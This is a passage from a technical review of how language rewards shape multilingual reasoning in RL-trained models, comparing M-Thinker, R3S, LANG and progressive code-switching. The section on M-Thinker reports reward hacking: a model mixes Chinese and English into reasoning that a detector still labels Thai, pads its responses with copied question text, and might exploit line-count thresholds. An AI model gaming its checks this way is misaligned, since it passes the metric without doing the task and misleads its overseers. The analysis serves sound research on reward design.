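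A trial run then uncovered a different kind of fault. The program sometimes calculated the reward without receiving the language instruction, so the score for obeying it was zero, with no warning. The researchers changed the training program so that it would not start without the instructed prompts, and afterwards they confirmed that the instructions had reached the reward. Testing with hostile responses could not have revealed this fault, because the reward was working correctly on incomplete input. Such tests also cover only the tricks that people think of, and trained models have found others.

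### When training on answers erodes a language

The two studies show that rewarding only answers does not always drive a model into English. Even in Park and colleagues' study, Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian on easy problems and Llama kept reasoning in Chinese. The Greek model kept reasoning in Greek without a KL penalty or a language reward.

The best explanation for the difference is the accuracy gap between languages. Llama did much worse in Ukrainian than in English, so English attempts had an advantage. In an early check on a Greek fine-tune, the researchers compared Greek and English reasoning on the same questions, with the answer language held fixed. Accuracy differed by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If English succeeds no more often than Greek, then by the formula above, training doesn't favour English. The model did write some English solutions during training,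 because some prompts asked for English reasoning about a Greek question, but it didn't start doing so on ordinary Greek questions.

Other differences may have helped the Greek model keep reasoning in Greek. Half of the ordinary prompts were in English, which gave it practice at matching the language of its reasoning to the question. It also had an easier way to earn more reward than switching languages, which was to add the required line missing from a quarter of its answers. The run was short, at 16,000 attempts in all, so a slow drift might not have had time to show. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed well over 1,000 steps on harder problems before most of its Korean disappeared.

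*Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) combines the two safeguards. It first fine-tunes a model to respond in Swahili, then uses GRPO with a separate language reward based on how closely the characters of the output match a machine-translated Swahili solution. The Greek result suggests that fine-tuning alone may be enough when the model reasons roughly equally well in both languages. The Greek researchers could test this by repeating their run with the basic reward for several thousand steps, on problems hard enough for reasoning in English to have an advantage.

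## M-Thinker and the ways models game a language reward

A model trained to stay in one language learns to satisfy the program that checks its language, which may accept text that a human reader would not. The clearest example involves M-Thinker, a method for training models to reason in the user's language, which researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University and Tencent published in October 2025. Their models passed the check almost every time in the languages used for training. In July 2026, a rival team repeated the training on other models and found that the program labelled reasoning full of Chinese and English as Thai.

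### What the different rewards pay for

DeepSeek's language reward is the share of words in the target language, so a slightly mixed answer loses only a little. The French company Mistral used a yes-or-no check for its first reasoning models, introduced in *Magistral* (2025). In its early experiments, a model trained without a language constraint had often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated a tenth of its English training problems into six languages, including French, Chinese and Russian. During training, it removed formulas and code from the question, reasoning and answer, and added 0.1 to the reward if fastText classified all three as the same language. A correct answer added 0.9.

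DeepSeek and Mistral both disclosed how their language rewards work, so other researchers could copy them. Li and colleagues could only suspect that Alibaba had added a language constraint to QwQ-32B. In *Magistral Small 2509*, the model card for a later version, Mistral also recommends a system prompt that tells the model to think and respond in the language of the input.

Later researchers made the language check a condition for getting the main reward. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LANG, which gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct, the format is right, and both the reasoning and the answer are in the question's language, and 0 otherwise. In *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a response that is in the right language and format and does not repeat itself gets 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. Any other response gets 0.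 M-Thinker instead gives −1 to any response in the wrong language or format.

The table compares the scores these rewards give to three correctly formatted responses. The mixed response has 80% of its words in the target language and fails the detector's check.

| Reward | Wrong answer, one language | Right answer, mixed | Right answer, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (share of words) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
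| Magistral (bonus) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LANG (all or nothing) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R3S (tiers) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| M-Thinker (penalty) | 0 | −1 | 1 to 2 |

Suppose a group of four has two wrong answers in one language and two right answers that mix languages. DeepSeek's and Mistral's rewards give the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. R3S and M-Thinker reverse these advantages, so training reinforces the wrong answers. The reward gap in R3S is only 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as M-Thinker's gap of 1. With LANG, all four rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from this group.

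The reversal matters less once the model can solve the problem in the target language. If one of the mixed-language answers were instead correct and in one language, R3S would give it an advantage of about +1.72 and each wrong answer about −0.49. Giving the language reward only to correct answers, as Apple's researchers did in a study of longer training, also avoids rewarding wrong answers for their language.

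### When almost nothing earns the reward

A model that rarely solves problems in Thai will rarely receive a strict reward. If 2% of its attempts are both correct and in Thai, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no such attempt. LANG and R3S address this problem by giving the model hints.

In LANG, the hint is the opening of a solution that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the question's language. The model starts training with the whole solution in its prompt, and the hint shrinks smoothly to nothing. Hints end sooner for groups of languages in which the model starts to succeed early. When Fan and colleagues tried a method that kept hints throughout training, the model came to depend on them. It earned more reward than a model trained without hints, but it did worse on the test, which had no hints, and repeated itself much more.

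LANG raised the share of responses that were both correct and in the question's language only modestly more than an ordinary language reward did. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 28.6% with LANG and 26.3% with the ordinary reward. The LANG paper reports a larger average gain of 24.1% across four models, but its introduction and results section give different baselines for that figure.

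R3S gives a model a hint only when all of its attempts at a problem in the target language fail. The hint is about 200 tokens from one of the model's own correct English solutions. With the hint, the model solved 70% to 80% of these problems at least once in the target language. Liu and colleagues also trained the model to translate questions, because it can fail a Thai problem by misreading the question as well as by reasoning badly.

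### How M-Thinker works

In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. To check a response, they ran the program langdetect on the reasoning and the answer. Langdetect had to find exactly one language in each, and that language had to match the question's.

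They also wanted the model to carry over what it could already do in English. For each training question, they took one of the model's own correct English solutions. DeepSeek-V3 then acted as a judge, comparing the intermediate results in that solution with those in the new response and scoring their agreement from 0 to 1. The whole reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the language or format is wrong}\\ a\,(1+c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

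where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the agreement score. Agreement therefore adds nothing to a wrong answer, but it can double the reward for a correct one.

The training began with about 20,000 solutions that an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 had written in the five languages. Zhang and colleagues kept only correct solutions that passed the language check, and fine-tuned the models on them. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning:

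1. The current model wrote eight responses to each translated question and eight to its English original.
2. The researchers kept questions for which some of the translated attempts, but not all, were correct and in the right language.
3. They chose a correct English solution at random as the reference for the agreement score.
4. They trained the model with GRPO on 3,000 of these questions per language.

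The next round repeated the process with the improved model. Choosing questions that the model sometimes solved in the target language also made it more likely that a group would contain at least one response worth reinforcing.

### The results on MMATH

MMATH has 374 mathematics problems, from school competitions and the MATH-500 set, in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues tested on all ten, including five they hadn't trained on. The table gives averages over the ten languages. "Both" means the answer was correct and the whole response passed the language check.

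| Model | Language consistency | Accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 50.4% | 72.0% | 46.9% |
| Distilled 7B, before training | 25.6% | 58.6% | 18.0% |
| 7B, answer reward only | 18.2% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| 7B, bonus of 0.1 for language | 75.1% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| M-Thinker-7B, one round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| M-Thinker-7B, two rounds | 96.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| M-Thinker-1.5B, two rounds | 89.5% | 44.6% | 40.7% |

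M-Thinker-7B beat DeepSeek-R1-0528, the updated R1, on the combined measure because it stayed in the right language far more often, although R1-0528 was eight points more accurate. R1-0528 passed the language check on only 73% of the English questions, while the small distilled model passed on 96%. Either R1-0528 sometimes left English, or langdetect misclassified some of its English writing.

M-Thinker's language consistency also varied outside the training languages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the check on 33% of Arabic questions after one round and 11% after two, while its pass rates in Spanish and Vietnamese stayed above 98%.

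The bonus of 0.1 worked very unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter model passed the check on more than 99% of French and Portuguese questions, about 90% of Japanese and Thai ones, and no Korean ones. The smaller model reasoned in the wrong language on every question in all five training languages. A correct answer earns 0.9, so the bonus can outweigh the advantage of reasoning in English only if English raises accuracy by less than about 11 percentage points. Judging by the answer-only model and one round of M-Thinker, this gap was roughly 2 to 13 points for the larger model and was widest for Korean. But the smaller model stopped reasoning in Portuguese despite a gap of only 7 points, so the accuracy gap doesn't fully explain the results.

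The agreement score helped somewhat. With one round of training, removing it lowered the smaller model's combined score from 36.9% to 34.4%. Using a small Qwen model as the judge lowered the combined score to 32.9%, which was worse than having no agreement score.

### Did M-Thinker remove the tradeoff?

Zhang and colleagues claim that their method "almost overcomes the trade-off" between language consistency and accuracy. They point out that M-Thinker's combined score exceeds the accuracy the starting model had when it could reason in any language. For the larger model, the figures are 62.2% and 58.6%. This shows that a model can learn to reason better in the user's language than it previously did in its default language.

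A model trained only to give correct answers, in any language, is a fairer comparison for M-Thinker than the starting model, which had none of this training. After one round of training, the answer-only model was more accurate than M-Thinker in the five training languages, by 8.7 points at the larger size and 14.4 points at the smaller size. Removing only the language reward from the smaller M-Thinker raised its accuracy by a similar amount, from 35.6% to 50.2%, but the model then answered every question in English. A second round of training for M-Thinker narrowed the gap, but the answer-only model was trained for only one round.

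R3S is stronger evidence that training can reduce the loss. On Qwen3-4B, its average accuracy in the five target languages was 63.7%, against 63.0% for training on answers alone, which left the model reasoning in the wrong language. With the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, however, R3S was nearly six points behind. R3S also included extra training in translation and English mathematics, so the language reward is not the only difference between the runs.

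Both teams measured language consistency with langdetect, which also determined the reward in training, so a model that had learned to fool it would still have scored very well on this measure in testing.

### A Thai solution full of Chinese and English

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University and Alibaba, looked at the text itself in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters using their own version of M-Thinker. One Thai question asked for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 is a terminating decimal. The required answer was the sum of the numerator and denominator of this probability, written as a fraction in lowest terms.

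An odd number has such a reciprocal only if it is a power of 5. Five of the 1,005 odd numbers qualify (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625), so the probability is 1/201 and the answer is 202. The model answered correctly, but a Thai reader would have struggled to follow its working, which switched between Thai, Chinese and English within single sentences. It used Chinese for words such as "therefore" and "must", English for phrases such as "reduced form", and a few words of Korean. Langdetect still gave a probability of more than 0.999999 that the response was Thai.

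The response copied the whole question in Thai near the beginning and quoted parts of it again later. Copying may have helped it pass, since it added Thai text without requiring any reasoning in Thai.

### Why a single label invites this

A detector's probability measures how strongly the evidence favours one language over the others, not how much of the text is in that language. A small majority of the text can push it close to 1. Suppose a simple detector splits a response into 100 pieces. Each Thai piece multiplies the odds of Thai over Chinese by 100, and each Chinese piece divides them by 100. With 55 Thai pieces and 45 Chinese ones, the ten extra Thai pieces bring the odds to 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of Thai. Real detectors are more complicated, but the example shows how nearly half a response could be in another language without changing the label.

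M-Thinker's requirement that langdetect find only one language doesn't solve this problem, because langdetect can give the second language a probability near zero even when the response contains some of it. A mixed response that passes earns the same language reward as one written wholly in Thai. The model can use whatever mixture gets the most answers right, as long as it keeps enough Thai for langdetect to label the response Thai. DeepSeek's reward, which is based on the share of words in the target language, would at least fall with each foreign word.

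The agreement score may add to the pressure. When every attempt in a group is correct and passes the check, Mistral's bonus gives them all the same reward, but M-Thinker still gives a higher reward to attempts whose intermediate results match the English solution. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to raise this score, adding just enough Thai to pass the detector. In their experiments, the same kind of whole-response label worked largely as intended with a plain bonus and no judge. That fits their explanation, but they didn't test it by removing only the agreement score from M-Thinker.

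They illustrate the gaming with one response and don't count how often it happened, but their test results give a rough idea. They labelled the language of each line of a response and required at least 90% of the lines to be in the target language. About a third of the correct MMATH answers from the smaller M-Thinker model failed this test, compared with a quarter for the plain bonus. At the larger size, the figures were about 12% and 5%. Some failures may be detector errors or ordinary language mixing rather than gaming.

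The Greek researchers tried to game their own reward with invented responses. A similar check before training might have revealed the weakness here, since a Thai solution with scattered Chinese words would have been an obvious response to try.

### How the July team changed the reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues call their alternative progressive code-switching, because the model goes through a stage of mixed-language reasoning before it uses only the target language. The method doesn't need a judge model or solutions in the target language from a stronger model.

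They begin with English solutions and translate a random 30% of the lines. Fine-tuning on these, together with ordinary English solutions, teaches the model to alternate between languages. Reinforcement learning then makes the language requirement stricter in stages:

1. For each response, a program removes the mathematics, runs langdetect on each line, and calculates the share of lines in the target language. Lines with no words don't count.
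2. The program compares this share with a threshold that starts at 10%.
3. A correct answer earns 1.1 if the response meets the threshold and 1 if it doesn't. A wrong answer earns 0.1 in any language. A response that repeats itself or has the wrong format earns 0.
4. Every 40 training steps, the program checks how many correct, well-formed responses meet the threshold. If at least 90% do, the threshold rises by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%.

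Reaching the maximum takes nine increases and therefore at least 360 of the 600 training steps. At each stage the model needs to change only a few more lines, which avoids a sudden move from English to a language in which it often fails. A right answer that mixes languages always receives a far higher reward than a wrong answer in one language. The team also added a KL penalty late in training and reset the reference model whenever the divergence grew too large.

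### What the change achieved

The table gives average MMATH results over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. In the last column, a response counts only if its answer is correct and at least 90% of its lines are in the target language.

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Lines in the target language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Answer reward only | 32.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
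| Qwen3-4B | Plain language bonus | 26.8% | 93.3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | M-Thinker | 35.2% | 86.4% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Progressive code-switching | 33.0% | 97.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer reward only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain language bonus | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | M-Thinker | 38.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Progressive code-switching | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

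Progressive code-switching had the highest combined score at both model sizes. It was as accurate as training on answers alone for the smaller model and less than two points behind for the larger one. M-Thinker was slightly more accurate than progressive code-switching at both sizes, as one would expect if some of its accuracy came from using languages it was not supposed to use.

The new method also outscored M-Thinker on the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark. Its combined score was 71.0% against M-Thinker's 52.5% with the smaller model, and 77.1% against 66.1% with the larger. The plain bonus came close to the new method with the larger model, at 74.2%, so a whole-response label doesn't always fail.

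Raising the threshold slowly seems to have helped accuracy. In another run, the team gave correct answers a bonus proportional to the share of lines in the target language. The model shifted to the target language sooner, but its accuracy was lower throughout training and ended only slightly above that of the model trained with the plain bonus.

Wang, Liu and colleagues produced these results by testing M-Thinker against their own method, progressive code-switching. They used different starting models from the original M-Thinker and fine-tuned their version of it on their own data. Their combined score also favours their method, since it uses the same line-by-line measure they used in training. Whether their method is better depends on how much foreign text a reader can accept. When they required only 80% of lines to be in the target language, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and progressive code-switching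 37.9%. When they required 95%, the scores were 22.9% and 34.3%.

Other teams have also had mixed results with M-Thinker. Fan and colleagues found that their version scored below a simple language reward. The R3S researchers, some of whom also worked on the July paper, found a clear gain on the distilled DeepSeek model but almost none on two Qwen3 models. They attribute this to Qwen3's reasoning already agreeing closely with its English reasoning before training, which left little improvement for the judge to reward. Their M-Thinker versions of Qwen3 almost always stayed in the required language, passing a whole-response language check 99.9% of the time.

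### Whether models can game the new reward

Counting lines creates its own weakness because a line can be any length. A response with 19 Thai lines of ten words each and one English line of 200 words would meet even the final threshold, since 95% of its lines would be Thai, even though less than half of its words would be.

Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for this trick in their own models. In four of the five languages, the longest lines in these models' responses were longer than those from the other methods. In French, the longest line averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 for the plain bonus and 145 for M-Thinker. But langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of these lines to the target language, and DeepSeek-V3, asked whether each line mixed languages, found mixing in no more than 1.6%. The DeepSeek-V3 result is more convincing, since langdetect had already accepted the mixed Thai solution.

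This is good evidence against the particular trick they had in mind. It doesn't rule out smaller amounts of foreign text in ordinary lines, which they didn't examine in the same way. If a model put one English word in every twenty-word Thai line, every line would probably still be labelled Thai, although 5% of the words would be English. Many readers may find that acceptable, especially if the words are technical terms. Training also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so it is unclear whether the method would keep longer reasoning in one language.

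## What reasoning in the user's language costs after longer training

Estimates of the accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the user's language range from zero to more than 20 percentage points, partly because researchers use the same term for different losses. In a study published in August 2026, Apple researchers trained models at length in each language. Compared with reasoning in English, reasoning in the user's language lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The loss was larger for languages such as Telugu.

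### Three costs under one name

To measure how much a language reward hurts performance, researchers train a model with and without it. DeepSeek did this with its small distilled model, and Park and colleagues did it with Llama in Ukrainian. The result depends on which language the model would reason in without the reward. If it would switch to English, as Llama did, the reward stops it from doing so. If it would stay in the user's language, the reward has only side effects, such as reinforcing wrong answers because they are in that language.

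A different pair of runs shows what a model loses by reasoning in the user's language instead of English. One run rewards reasoning in the question's language, and the other rewards reasoning in English. Because both have a language reward, its side effects should roughly cancel, and most of the difference between the runs should come from the languages themselves.

Researchers can also force a finished model to reason in one language, for example by blocking tokens from other languages, which lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 5.6 points. Drops measured this way partly reflect the model's lack of practice in the language, which training might correct.

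The measured loss in accuracy from reasoning in the user's language depends on which results are compared. Suppose a model rewarded only for correct answers comes to reason in English and solves 60% of a set of Thai problems. A second copy, also rewarded for reasoning in English, solves 58%, and a third, also rewarded for reasoning in Thai, solves 54%. Forcing the first copy to reason in Thai lowers its score to 45%. A researcher could correctly report the loss from Thai reasoning as 6 points (the third copy against the first), 4 points (the third against the second) or 15 points (the first copy before and after forcing).

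### How the Apple team trained its models

*GRPO Beyond English* covers nine starting models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. Three had only pretraining, and the rest had already learned to follow instructions. The team trained them in each of 11 languages separately and in all 11 together. Each run had 500 steps of 64 problems, with eight attempts at each problem. That makes 256,000 attempts, 16 times as many as in each run of the Greek study.

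The problems were puzzles that a program generated from templates, including arithmetic, logic and small board games. The program made a type of puzzle harder once a model had succeeded in more than 70% of its last 32 attempts, and could make it easier if the model succeeded in fewer than 10%. A model that was weak in Telugu therefore got easier problems in Telugu, so training was less likely to stall because the model gave too few right answers.

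A right answer earned 1 point, plus 0.5 for the required format and 0.5 for reasoning in the rewarded language. A wrong answer earned nothing. If q_T and q_E are the chances of a right answer when reasoning in the user's language and in English, and the format is always right, the reward favours the user's language only when

$$2\,q_T > 1.5\,q_E, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{q_E}{q_T} < \frac{4}{3}.$$

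When only correct answers earn the language bonus, which language earns more reward depends on the ratio between the model's chances of solving the problem in each. If wrong answers could also earn the bonus, it would depend on the difference. The bonus here is enough to favor Thai when the model's chance of success is 90% in English and 70% in Thai, but not when it is 6% in English and 4% in Thai. The language reward is therefore weakest on problems that the model seldom solves in the user's language.

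The team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all eight answers to a question are right and one is in the wrong language, that answer's advantage is −0.44, compared with −2.65 under the standard formula. In a group with four right answers in the rewarded language and four wrong answers, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Correctness therefore had more influence than language, unlike in some of the earlier examples with DeepSeek's reward.

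### Which models the comparison covers

The team rewarded native-language reasoning only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial chains of thought for that language were written in it, because GRPO can't reinforce something the model never does. At 2.5%, about 18% of groups of eight attempts, or roughly 12 groups per training step, contain at least one in the language.

All three pretrained-only Qwen3 models and both Gemma models met this condition in all ten languages other than English. SmolLM3 and most of the other Qwen3 models met it only in Chinese, because they otherwise reasoned almost entirely in English. The main comparison between native and English reasoning therefore covers five of the nine models.

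The team then removed 8 of the 50 pairs of runs because one model in each pair had not learned to reason in the language it was rewarded for using. Before training, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base reasoned about Chinese questions in Chinese 51% of the time and in English 24%. After training with a reward for English, it used Chinese 90% of the time and English 3%. It shifted toward Japanese in the same way. By the formula above, the shift toward Chinese could happen if, early in training, attempts in Chinese were right more than a third more often than attempts in English.

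Removing these pairs makes sense because both models in each pair reason in the same language. Doing so only slightly raises the average advantage of English on the language used in training, from 2.4 points to 2.8.

The 2.5% condition matters more because it excludes most of the cases in which a model already had a strong tendency to reason in English, as many widely used reasoning models do. Their loss could be larger, since they were trained to produce long reasoning mainly in English. The Greek study suggests that they could be included by fine-tuning them on solutions in the user's language before reinforcement learning begins.

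### A small average and some large gaps

The native-language reward controlled the reasoning language well. On questions in the training language, the models reasoned in that language in 94.9% of responses. With the reward for English, they reasoned in English in 90.7% of responses. English reasoning was more accurate on average for each of the five models, by 1.3 to 4.1 points. The gap was fairly small for French, Chinese, Japanese and German, and much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

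These averages combine easy and hard tests. They also include 13 types of puzzle that were too hard for a larger Qwen3 model. The small models barely improved on these puzzles with either reward, which pulls the average gap towards zero. The detailed results for Qwen3-4B-Base show how much the gap varies between tests. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the model's scores on the harder parts of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark.

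| Language of training and test | Gain when rewarded for that language | Gain when rewarded for English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Bengali | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| Telugu | 6.1 | 14.6 |

Reasoning in German reduced this model's gain on hard mathematics by about a fifth, and reasoning in Telugu reduced it by more than half. On easy mathematics in German, the gains were 66.0 and 67.0 points, so the choice of reasoning language made little difference.

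Apple's researchers ran each setting only once, so a gap for one model in one language could be partly chance. The average over 42 pairs of runs is more reliable.

The language of the training questions also affects accuracy, separately from the language of the reasoning. Across the nine models rewarded for reasoning in English, training on Swahili questions raised accuracy on Swahili puzzles by 32.2 points, compared with 17.3 points for training on English questions. A developer who cares only about right answers in Swahili therefore has good reason to train on Swahili questions, even if the model reasons about them in English.

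*GRPO Beyond English* measures how much worse a model performs when trained to reason in the user's language instead of English. Every run included a language reward, so the study doesn't show how adding one affects performance. A model free to choose or mix languages might have done better than the models trained to reason in either the user's language or English.

### Damage to other languages

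A model trained to reason in one language may keep using it for questions in other languages. Models trained with a native-language reward in a single language were tested on questions in other languages. They reasoned in the training language in 51% of responses, in the question's language in 35%, and in English in 9%. A model trained in Thai might reason in Thai about a French question, which would help neither a French reader nor an English-speaking auditor. Models trained in all 11 languages together consistently reasoned in the question's language, even when it was outside the training set.

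Some models also lost abilities they had before training. The smaller Gemma model's average score on easy mathematics across all the test languages fell sharply after it was trained to reason in Swahili. The larger one's fell sharply after training to reason in Bengali. Both models improved when trained on the same questions with a reward for reasoning in English. But the smaller model had no such drop with Bengali, nor the larger one with Swahili, so the language alone does not predict these failures.

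Other losses occurred even when models were rewarded for reasoning in English, so native-language reasoning didn't cause them. The three Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics in the language of their training questions. Including English questions in training reduced such losses, and training on English alone mostly prevented them. The team used no KL penalty and suggests that one might have helped, though it could also have limited the gains.

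### Forcing a language without the practice

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, reported larger losses from forcing a language on finished models. They tested four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and two Skywork-OR1 models on AIME and GPQA questions, and on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages. Instructing a model to think in a given language often failed. On AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model nearly always reasoned in English when told to think in French, and mostly in Chinese when told to think in Japanese.

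The researchers then wrote the opening sentence of the model's reasoning in the requested language, stating that it would think in that language, and let the model continue. On AIME, this raised the share of responses in the requested language from 46% to 98% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy for four of the six models, with the instruction alone and with the opening sentence.

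| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 7B | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy loss shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, only the share of accuracy lost shrinks, from about half to a third for the distilled models in the table. In percentage points, the larger Skywork model lost slightly more than the smaller one.

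Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the same method with eight models on general-knowledge questions. In Yoruba, a West African language, all eight lost accuracy, by 2 to 22 points. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model fell from 26% to 8%. Guessing among four choices would score 25%, so this model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and its score is little evidence of how well it reasoned.

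Forcing a model to reason in the user's language sometimes improved its scores. A distilled model with 70 billion parameters improved from 51% to 62% in Bengali and from 65% to 75% in Hindi, while the share of its reasoning in those languages rose from under 5% to 91% and 73%, respectively. The questions tested knowledge rather than long calculations, so reasoning in English may have had less of an advantage.

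### Why the losses differ

Practice may explain the smaller losses in the Apple study. Its models made hundreds of thousands of attempts with a reward for using the user's language, while Qi and colleagues pushed models to write in languages they seldom used. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 or 250 solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then matched the requested language more often but still lost accuracy. A few hundred examples can teach a model which language to use, but probably not how to solve hard problems in it.

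The difficulty of the tests also explains part of the difference. On MGSM, the six models that Qi and colleagues tested lost an average of 3.4 points, which is within the range of the Apple averages. Most of the double-digit losses came from AIME, which is much harder, and the Apple results for Qwen3-4B-Base also show a larger gap on harder mathematics. The starting models differed as well. A distilled model has learned long reasoning mainly from English and Chinese examples, so reasoning in Thai is unlike most of that training. A model with only pretraining has been trained less strongly to reason in particular languages.

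A fairer test of whether practice helps would be to fine-tune the distilled models until they produce some reasoning in each language, then train them for as long as Apple's researchers trained theirs. Comparing their AIME scores before and after this longer training would show how much of the accuracy loss practice can remove.

### Using several languages to explore

Using varied languages during training can also help a model find correct answers. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called polyGRPO, in which the model wrote five responses to each training question. The prompt left the language open for one response and named a randomly chosen language for each of the other four. The reward covered correctness and format, but not language.

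Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 75.9% on MGSM after this training, compared with 73.0% after ordinary GRPO with English responses. But the model didn't keep using a variety of languages. By the third pass through the data, it answered Thai and Bengali questions in English more than 99% of the time when no particular language was required, though its reasoning still included some terms from the question's language.

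The researchers then trained a version to stay in the user's language. They named a language in every prompt and added a reward of 1 when fastText identified the response as being in that language. When the test prompt didn't name a language, accuracy on MGSM fell to 74.4%, and only 52% of responses matched the question's language. When the prompt did name the language, accuracy fell further, to 66.0%, with the largest drop in Telugu, from 44.8% to 12.8%. The paper reports that 99.1% of responses matched with these prompts, but its match rates for every language are identical to those for a different method, so they may be a copying error.

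Wu and colleagues changed the prompts along with the reward, so the 1.5-point drop isn't due to the reward alone. In a separate run without the reward, naming a language in every prompt lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The roughly 1.2 points left for the reward could easily be chance, since each setup was run only once.

A much simpler method did as well here. The researchers started each response from the original polyGRPO model with a short word or phrase in the user's language, such as "D'accord," for French. Accuracy was 74.3%, and 99.1% of responses were in the right language. On easy arithmetic, forcing a language on a finished model can therefore reduce accuracy no more than training it with a language reward does, at least when the training is this short. Wu and colleagues call their work on the reward preliminary and note that the reward's size and form may matter.

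### Training on millions of solutions first

In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) trained models on far more examples in the user's language. They used a Qwen3 model to translate about 2.5 million English questions, chains of thought and answers into German, French, Italian and Spanish. For each language, they fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B on the translations, then trained them with a variant of GRPO on 20,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the language reward had a weight of 0.2.

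Both models had reasoned only in English before this training. Fine-tuning raised the share of their reasoning in the target language to between 73% and 97%, and it was 100% after reinforcement learning, according to the same detector that determined the reward. SmolLM3 had met Apple's 2.5% condition only in Chinese, so fine-tuning can prepare a model for languages in which it almost never reasons.

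Fine-tuning alone lowered OpenThinker3's scores on mathematics and science by 25 to 34 points, and SmolLM3's by 4 to 11. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. The table compares the original models, which reasoned in English about questions in each language, with the final models, which reasoned in the language of the question.

| Language | Model | Mathematics and science | Knowledge and reading |
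|---|---|---|---|
| German | SmolLM3 | 61.6% → 61.6% | 65.5% → 65.9% |
| German | OpenThinker3 | 61.3% → 57.7% | 58.4% → 63.8% |
| Italian | SmolLM3 | 62.2% → 65.1% | 67.6% → 75.2% |
| Italian | OpenThinker3 | 61.3% → 58.2% | 65.4% → 71.3% |
| Spanish | SmolLM3 | 60.8% → 54.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| Spanish | OpenThinker3 | 69.2% → 48.4% | 70.7% → 66.7% |
| French | SmolLM3 | 59.7% → 55.5% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
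| French | OpenThinker3 | 67.3% → 52.0% | 68.5% → 65.4% |

Averaged over all six tests, the final models matched or beat the originals in German and Italian, as Gurgurov and colleagues report. But OpenThinker3 did worse on mathematics and science in both languages and made up for it on the other tests. In Spanish and French, only the French OpenThinker3 model regained most of the overall average it had lost in fine-tuning (13.3 of 22.5 points), although the researchers write that the models in both languages did. The other three Spanish and French models regained between a seventh and a third.

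Spanish and French did worse than Italian, which is odd because they are at least as widely used. The difference may come from chance in training or from settings that suited some languages better. Each score is an average over five test runs, which doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

This experiment doesn't measure any of the three losses separately. The original models had none of the extra training, so gains from the new data can offset losses from the change of language. For example, SmolLM3 improved from 74.3% to 77.0% on English tests when the researchers fine-tuned it on the English version of the data. To isolate the effect of the language, they would need to train a second copy of the model through both stages with English reasoning and test it on the same German or Spanish questions.

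### The measured costs side by side

The drops in accuracy below are in percentage points. Only rows with the same kind of comparison measure the same drop, and even these rows differ in their tests and languages.

| Study | Comparison | Models | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Language reward against none | One distilled model, 7B | Little or none in mathematics, slight in coding |
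| Park and colleagues | Language reward against none, in Ukrainian | Llama-3.2-3B | 8 to 9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Language reward and changed prompts against neither | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.5, or 9.9 when the test prompt names the language |
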